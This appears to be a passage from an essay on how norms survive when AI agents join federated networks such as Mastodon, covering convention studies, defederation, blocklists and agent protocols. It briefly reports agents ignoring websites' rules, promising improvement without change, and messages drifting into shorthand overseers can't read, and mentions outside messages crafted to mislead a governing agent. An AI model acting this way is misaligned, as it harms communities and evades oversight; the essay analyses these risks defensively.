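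Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how copies of one model influence one another. They repeatedly paired 24 copies at random and asked each to pick one of ten letters. Both copies in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five meetings, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. The whole group still settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds.

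The researchers then ran games with only two letters to choose from and had some agents insist on a different letter from the rest of the group. Experiments with people suggest that about a quarter of a group must do this before everyone else switches. Among the models, the share ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one letter even when no agent insisted on the other.

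These models date from 2023 and 2024, and giving up a letter is a much smaller loss than giving up an income from spam, so 2% is not a reliable threshold for any real server. But an operator who wanted to change how other people's agents behaved might need surprisingly few agents that never changed their own behavior.

Larger groups can also become more alike. Anagnou and Salge summarise a 2026 study by Flint and colleagues, who simulated bigger populations using choices measured from real models. Different runs could settle on different words in small populations, but above a certain size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. One of the main advantages of a network with many servers is that each can develop its own customs. This advantage could weaken if agents running on the same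 model made up most of the membership, because many servers might end up with the same customs.

Shared instructions can also change many agents' behavior at once. Moltbook's agents belonged to thousands of different people, but they all downloaded the same instruction file. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' visits from four hours to 30 minutes, and Ayan counted 4.4 million comments that day, more than on any other. Daily posts fell by 48% after the checklist was redesigned around 1 March.

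An update to a widely used model could have a similar effect on agents spread over many servers. In the public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens on average, while its o1-mini contributed 5.4. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini would have made an agent much less cooperative, even with the same instructions. Shared models may also help explain why so many agents wrote to Jeff Sebo. If forty copies of a model look for a philosopher who cares about AI, they are likely to choose the same person.

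Similarity can also help, because when one company's agents all cause the same problem, a single correction can fix them all, as iLands' unsubscribe link did for recipients. A server could limit how many of its declared agents run on one model, but it would have to rely on operators to name the model. Only 1.5% of Moltbook's agents had profiles that named theirs.

### Whether agents could be better members than people

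A well-trained agent has advantages over a human newcomer. It reads the rules before it posts and doesn't lose its temper when someone corrects it. A developer could also train a model once on a community's customs, and the training would carry over to every copy. Feng and colleagues found less hostility in Moltbook's comments than in Reddit's. The agent Arkady gave up its toot.wales account because it couldn't meet the terms, which many people would have ignored.

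Agents may also respond to social pressure. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in simulated meetings after other participants had argued for the opposite side. Five of the six models were more likely to give in when the vote had social consequences, for example when it was public or counted towards a performance review. Such an agent might learn from a community's disapproval.

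But going along with the group is useful only if the group behaves well, since the same tendency could lead an agent to join in a flood. Good manners can also be a sign of indifference, because agents that never return to a discussion have little chance to quarrel. On Moltbook, 91.4% of those who started a discussion never commented in it again. Agents may apologise and promise to improve without changing what they do, so Anagnou and Salge recommend judging them by their actions.

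The strongest reason to doubt that AI agents will uphold norms is that operators decide what their agents are for. Most of the agents in ScrapeBench ignored websites' rules when their users told them to. The minting agents on Moltbook broke local customs because their operators wanted tokens, not because they had failed to learn the customs.

Training probably matters most when an operator means well but gives vague instructions. An agent told to "help out on this server" has to work out the rest from its training, and a considerate model will do that better than a careless one. Training matters much less when the operator profits from breaking the norm and says so in the prompt.

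AI agents sometimes adopt norms, but a well-behaved majority doesn't protect a network for long if nobody restrains the others. If 95 out of 100 agents post twice a day and the other five post spam 200 times a day, the network gets 190 posts a day from the 95 and 1,000 from the five. The good agents could report the spam, but false reports would then become a problem, as they did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. Server administrators deciding whether to admit an agent therefore learn more from what its operator wants it to do than from how politely it writes. Wikipedia already asks bot applicants what their bot is for.

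## Rules across many servers that share one protocol

Wikipedia's editors only have to ask once what an agent is for, while on Mastodon each server's moderators have to ask separately, and an agent rejected from one server can apply to another. But if one server's moderators stop enforcing its norms, moderators on other servers can continue to enforce theirs. The argument that norms must erode doesn't account for this, because it treats the network as a single community that keeps or loses its norms as a whole.

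### Many authorities and nobody in charge

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines governance as polycentric when several independent authorities operate in the same domain. Governance is nested when small units belong to larger ones that settle matters affecting them all, as with Valencia's canals in a drought. Mastodon is polycentric but hardly nested. A harasser there answers to the staff of his own server, the staff of every server that receives his posts, and perhaps a hosting company or a court, but no server's staff can overrule another's.

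Even so, some norms hold across servers without anyone having enacted them. Connected Places' *A small door in a large wall* describes a thread that drew hundreds of replies hostile to AI. The people who replied used servers with different rules and administrators, and most had never met. Each reply may have been acceptable on its author's own server, but the recipient got all of them, and no moderator had authority over the whole thread. Someone who dislikes this consensus can start a new server but will still encounter it in replies from other servers.

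Written rules also spread between servers. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2022 interviews with 40 community leaders, 17 of them from Mastodon and compatible servers. Several of the 17 had copied their rules from mastodon.social, the largest server, and some had signed a shared moderation covenant, because they wanted to look responsible to administrators who might otherwise cut them off. Copying a rule is much easier than enforcing it, so the servers probably agree less than their written rules suggest. But the threat of being cut off clearly influenced people before anyone had carried it out.

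### What one server can do to another

Moderators have milder options than defederation. They can report an account to its own server and see whether anyone acts. They can also limit the whole server, which Mastodon used to call silencing. According to labyrinth.social's policy, a silenced server's posts disappear from public timelines, but members can still follow people there. Labyrinth.social may also refuse images from a server it has silenced. Defederation stops all messages between the two servers. On Mastodon it also deletes the follows between them, and members don't get their followers back if the moderators change their minds.

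Defederation punishes a group for what some of its members did. If ten people on a server of 3,000 harass others and its staff ignore the reports, any server that defederates it also cuts off the 2,990 people who harassed no one.

In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) measured what happened after 214 defederations in 2021 and 2022. They followed 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers. Each had replied to someone on the other side in the three months before the block. They matched each account with a similar, unaffected one.

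A typical account on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, while the account it was matched with posted 22.8. Accounts on the blocking servers lost no more activity than their matches did. Software scored each post's toxicity by how likely it was to drive people out of a discussion, and these scores didn't measurably change on either side.

So defederation seems to do little harm to the server that uses it, and it contains bad behaviour without correcting it. The lack of correction isn't surprising, because nobody tells the blocked server's users that they were blocked, let alone why. But Colglazier and colleagues left out accounts that went through defederations on more than one day, so their results provide little evidence about servers that most of the network shuns. The drop in posting may not carry over to agents, since an agent posts as often as its operator wants.

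### Shared blocklists

Few administrators have time to investigate thousands of servers, so some use blocklists that others maintain. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 of them (20.1%) published the list of servers they blocked, and 169 of those gave reasons. Spam was a reason on 70% of those 169 lists, harassment or trolling on 50%, and bots on 47%. Servers with more than 1,000 users published their lists about three times as often as those with fewer than 25.

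Maintainers of shared lists use different criteria for including servers. Seirdy Tier-0 generally includes a server once at least 15 of 27 chosen blocklists contain it. FediNuke is a shorter list of the worst cases, and The Bad Space, a searchable catalogue, requires independent decisions by at least two communities. A high threshold protects servers from one administrator's grudge, but only if the blocklists are compiled independently. If ten of the 27 automatically copied the same list, one person's mistake would count ten times toward the threshold.

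An excluded server may also struggle to appeal, because Seirdy Tier-0 and Garden Fence, another shared list, don't name all the servers whose lists they use. Garden Fence's maintainers acknowledge a bias towards English-language sources. A moderator who can't read Portuguese, for instance, may read the complaint about a Brazilian server but not the conversation that led to it.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether these lists reduce abuse. Two cases from IFTAS's monitoring suggest that leaving each administrator to decide separately works unevenly. Most of the services it monitors were already blocking the server whose domain the FBI seized, but few servers had blocked the neglected servers where the pro-Russian propaganda accounts were thriving. Every administrator has a reason to block a notorious server, but very little reason to block a neglected one with a few odd news accounts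 among its ordinary members.

### The Usenet Death Penalty

Usenet's administrators were excluding whole providers long before Mastodon existed. Under the Usenet Death Penalty, volunteers sent automatic cancellations for every message from a provider that tolerated spam, and other servers deleted those messages. According to *usenet death penalty*, an encyclopedia article, the volunteers announced the penalty in advance and gave the provider several chances to fix the problem. The penalty worked only if many servers took part, or most of the major ones that relayed messages between the others.

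In August 1997 a group imposed this penalty on UUNET, a large internet provider. Tech Monitor reported that between a third and a half of Usenet's spam had recently come through UUNET, and that the block cancelled all of its customers' messages, not just the spam. The group lifted the penalty within days, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam. Its spokesman, quoted in *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), credited action by UUNET but also filtering at other sites and spammers' moves to other services, so some of the spam had only moved elsewhere.

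In January 2000, Usenet volunteers got Excite@Home to curb its spam by threatening to cancel its users' posts, after the company had ignored complaints. Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* expected tens of thousands of servers to take part, although EarthLink and America Online didn't honour such cancellations. Early estimates in The Register's *Excite@Home escapes Usenet Death Penalty* (2000) showed that the company's spam fell to about a tenth of its earlier level within a week. The volunteers called off the penalty but warned that they would impose it without notice if the spam returned within a month. They put the British provider Blueyonder on a similar 30-day probation in 2002, and The Register (2002) quoted one of them saying that the purpose was "to seek remedy".

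These companies gave in because they had paying customers who wanted to post and could control what those customers did. The same pressure would work on a company like iLands, but not on an operator who sets up servers only to send spam, because such an operator has no other customers to lose.

### An operator with a hundred domains

Suppose an operator buys a hundred domain names at $10 each and runs a Mastodon-compatible server on every one. A single rented machine can host them all. Each server has 50 agents with friendly profiles, and the 5,000 agents write to people across the network. The operator administers every server, so nobody else has to approve the agents' accounts.

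Servers normally accept messages from any server they haven't blocked. If the moderators of all 1,807 servers in Zhang and colleagues' sample spent five minutes investigating each domain, they would need about 15,000 hours in total. If they all relied on a shared list that included a domain only after 15 administrators had blocked it, those 15 would need 125 hours in total, and everyone else could copy the result.

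The list also has to add domains quickly. Suppose each domain earns $2 a day until it is listed. If listing takes four days, the operator loses $2 per domain and has no reason to buy more. If it takes 30 days, the operator makes $50 per domain, or $5,000 in all, and can buy another hundred. A threshold of 15 protects honest servers from hasty judgements, but it gives the operator more time.

If the list counted every server's decisions, the operator of a hundred servers would have a hundred votes. Seirdy's maintainer avoids this by choosing the 27 sources personally. A tool called Fediseer instead lets servers vouch for one another in a "chain of trust". If one server carelessly vouched for the operator's first server, that server could vouch for the others, although the chain would then show where they came from.

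Moderators could also reverse the default and accept messages only from an allowlist of approved servers. Messages from the hundred domains would then reach nobody. The operator would have to get agents onto an approved server, where the staff could refuse or remove them. This would make norms among the approved servers much easier to defend.

Under the usual default, a retired teacher who starts a server for her choir can write to a singer on another server the same evening. But if every server used an allowlist, she would have to persuade their administrators one by one, and none of them would have heard of her. Administrators also couldn't realistically review every server properly. In November 2026, mastodon.help listed a small solarpunk server with 41 active members that already had a record of 42,123 other servers. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 700 hours.

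Administrators would probably approve the servers their members already use and ignore the rest. The teacher would give up and join a large approved server. She could still talk to people on the network, but nobody could start an independent server without permission from the existing ones. An allowlist is reasonable for a children's server or a support group. If every server used one, the network would keep its norms by giving up the openness that distinguishes it from an ordinary social media company.

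A better default may be to limit unfamiliar servers until they have a record. The choir's friends could follow it from the first day, but its posts wouldn't yet appear in strangers' timelines. This waiting period is a form of dues for servers instead of individuals. The operator could let a hundred domains mature in parallel, so moderators should check whether a server has had real conversations with their own members, not just how old it is. Agents can have such conversations too, so this would slow the operator down without stopping them.

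### Where each protocol allows exclusion

The hundred domains help the operator only because Mastodon's moderators make many decisions about whole servers. *fr 150 on ice verification and presence as harm*, a newsletter article, describes servers on ActivityPub as opinionated communities that choose which others to connect with. Bluesky and Nostr separate the storage of posts from the communities that read them, so exclusion happens elsewhere.

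| | Mastodon (ActivityPub) | Bluesky (AT Protocol) | Nostr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can close an account | Its server's staff | Its host, but the user may be able to move | Nobody |
| Who can keep its posts from readers | Each receiving server | Mainly the company behind the reader's app | Each relay and each app |
| What the reader can choose | A server, and personal blocks | An app, labelling services and personal blocks | Relays, an app and its filters |
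| Whether a hundred domains help a spammer | Yes, until other servers block them | Only a little, if the main app judges accounts wherever they are stored | They are unnecessary, because keys are free |

Bluesky's arrangement handles the thought experiment best. The company banned most of the fake accounts on Post-X Society's trap server, even though it doesn't run that server. A single decision by Bluesky, right or wrong, applies to nearly everyone who uses its app. A user who disagrees has to find another app that works just as well.

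Nostr gives its users the most freedom but also requires the most work from them. Someone who gets too many replies from agents can switch to a relay that charges a fee or an app that hides strangers, but they have to find one first. Shared norms are also hard to maintain when two people reading the same discussion see different replies, because one may never see an insult that the other thinks everyone should condemn.

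### Whether defence favours large servers

Critics of defederation argue that it pushes people towards a few large servers, as spam filtering did with email. Members of a small server can lose their contacts because of one moderator's conduct. In 2025 people circulated right-wing Reddit posts that they attributed to a moderator of Fosstodon, a Mastodon server for people interested in open-source software. According to Fediverse Report, both of Fosstodon's administrators decided to quit, and several other servers defederated from it or threatened to.

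In *Staying with Fosstodon*, one member, drdrang (2025), considered moving to mastodon.social, reasoning that "If it goes down, that’s pretty much the end of Mastodon". This is sensible for one person, but if everyone does it, mastodon.social becomes too important for anyone to block, and its moderators effectively set the minimum standard for the network. An operator of AI agents would then need to get past only one set of moderators to reach most people.

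Portable accounts weaken this objection. If leaving a server is easy, people can risk joining a small one. Mastodon lets them take their followers along but not their old posts, and moving is much harder if the old server has vanished. The AT Protocol improves on this by letting them move their posts too. A bad reputation can also follow an account's identifier between servers, which is useful against agents, though an operator can always create a new identifier.

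Portability doesn't give users a reason to choose a small host, and most Bluesky users have stayed on the company's own. Small servers also need help with moderation. Shared blocklists and spam tools can provide some, but administrators have been slow to cooperate more closely. IFTAS set up an online community for moderators, but few were using it after 18 months, according to Fediverse Report. The objection therefore still has force, more because large servers have staff on duty when spam arrives than because they intend to take over.

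Drdrang didn't move from Fosstodon to mastodon.social after all. The username was already taken there, which prompted a closer look at whether other servers were really cutting Fosstodon off. A new team was also taking over Fosstodon's administration. Public blocklists that give reasons would help in such cases, because members could check how isolated their server was before they panicked.

### What agent protocols leave out

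Developers have also created protocols specifically for agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another and give it a task, and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) structures negotiations between agents.

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked these three in June, along with ERC-8004's registries and a routing protocol called ANP. They looked for six functions: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving minority views, referring decisions to a human, and keeping a record that others can check. Each function earned two points for full support and one for partial support, and the highest score was 2 out of 12. None of the five could express a vote, a recorded dissent or a referral to a human, and none had a procedure for admitting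 or removing a member.

Suppose five agents have to decide whether a software design meets a company's security rules. Under A2A, one agent can send another the text "I vote no." But the protocol doesn't define who may vote, how many votes are enough, or what happens to the objection afterwards, so each developer has to invent their own rules. A2A allows extensions, and Kang and Diponegoro thought these could narrow the gap within six to twelve months, though nobody had proposed one for governance at the time.

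ActivityPub would also score badly on this test, since it has no procedure for voting or for admitting members. Mastodon's communities handle both outside the protocol, through the people who run servers. Low scores therefore don't prove that agents can't have working norms. The more serious difference is that an agent using A2A doesn't have to belong to any community that could expel it. The test also treats norm enforcement as part of deliberation and voting, although Ostrom's commons depended heavily on people who watched for violations and penalized them.

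Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, applied a much longer checklist to the agents, tools and sites around OpenClaw, the program that most Moltbook agents used. The checklist's 64 functions came from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs. At most 19% of these functions had any supporting infrastructure, and nothing coordinated the parts. A lack of infrastructure for a function doesn't show that anyone was harmed, so the percentage is less useful than Ruan's practical point that institutions are easier to design before habits are established.

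### Norms that nobody can change

In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues also worry about informal practices in open environments, where agents from different organisations meet and nobody has authority over all of them. A practice can spread there because it happens to work, then become very hard to change once enough agents rely on it, even after the agents that started it have gone.

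Norms can also be too hard to change, which is the opposite of norm erosion. Suppose a few hundred shopping agents begin to trust any seller with 50 positive ratings. Sellers adapt, new agents copy the rule, and soon 100,000 agents use it. Then people discover that ratings are easy to fake. If one agent switches to a better test alone, few sellers may be able to pass it, so its operator has a reason to keep the bad rule. Email's unverified "From" address has been similarly hard to fix.

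There are small signs that agents create practices of this kind. In AI Village, a long-running experiment with agents that share an environment, the agents built a public page for contacting outside agents and revised its conventions when these caused trouble. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen agents take over such infrastructure at scale. They also warn that agents' messages could drift into shorthand that people can't read, so moderators might not notice that a norm had formed.

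One argument for building shared infrastructure now is that adding it later would cost more. Cryptographic standards for agent identities exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the identities. Let's Encrypt filled a comparable gap for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. An equivalent for agents would help servers recognise honest operators, but somebody would have to pay for it, and no one has the authority to make every operator use it.

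In April 2026, the Decentralized Social Networking Protocol (DSNP) launched a governance framework for deciding who may change the protocol's rules. The institute behind it consulted more than 100 people over about a year. Anyone can apply to join the governance group by registering in a stakeholder category and signing its agreements. Other projects can reuse the documents, which build on a Linux Foundation template. Such a process could help people replace a bad technical rule before it becomes permanent. But the announcement overstates the framework's reach by presenting it as an answer to millions of ungoverned agents, since a charter for the people who maintain a protocol doesn't stop an agent from misusing it.

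### Where shared rules could come from

Some researchers doubt that an open network of agents forms a society with shared norms to protect. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that a society needs members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough people or agents interacting over time. They conclude that agents posting and trading across the internet without a common protocol, norms or a way to settle disputes would be only a collection of individuals.

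This fits the agents that write to strangers from their own mail servers. They share no norms that could erode, and the norms at risk belong to the people who receive the mail. It fits Mastodon less well. Lee and colleagues expect a platform or similar system to impose the rules, but nobody runs all of Mastodon, and its users still share a protocol, habits and a crude way to end disputes.

A second group wants to build the missing institutions into protocols. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer proposes "Know Your Agent" standards, modelled on banks' identity checks. An agent would carry proof of its identity, of the person or company it acts for, and of the limits on its authority, and would keep records that others could check. Each site would still decide whether to let the agent in. A protocol is appealing because no single company would control it, and the people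 running a small server could hold an agent's operator to account without knowing them personally.

Protocols work well for checks with definite answers, such as whether a signature is valid or an agent has exceeded its spending limit, but they can't determine whether a joke in a support group was cruel. An operator can also leave out an agent's credentials unless servers refuse everyone without them. It is therefore better to handle identity and delegation in the protocol and leave manners to communities.

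In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider suggests that agents might help those communities govern themselves. He has long criticised what he calls "implicit feudalism", in which whoever runs a server or group holds nearly all the power. He earlier proposed software with interchangeable parts, such as a voting module that could remove an administrator, but it was hard to build and never caught on widely. He now thinks, reluctantly, that an AI agent with administrative powers might do better if it followed a constitution that members wrote in ordinary language.

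On an art server, the constitution might say that two-thirds of members can replace a moderator, and that critics should be frank about drawings but kind to beginners. The agent would hold the vote and change the moderator's permissions, and would use the rule about criticism as guidance when somebody complained about a harsh review. Members wouldn't need to know how to program. Schneider suggests checks such as a supermajority vote that can override the agent, and limits that the platform sets for every community.

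He also gives reasons for doubt. Models have biases from their training, and research by his colleagues suggests that people may use the time they save to manage the bots. Outside agents could also write messages designed to mislead the governing agent, or outvote the members through fake accounts, so the server would first need a sound boundary rule.

With such a rule in place, the idea is worth trying on small servers, especially for routine work that volunteers struggle to finish. It could also make administrators more accountable. Schneider belongs to Social.coop, a Mastodon server whose members make decisions together, and says its technical volunteers sometimes carry out those decisions slowly or not at all. An agent could act on a vote the same day, though the volunteers who control the machine could still switch it off.
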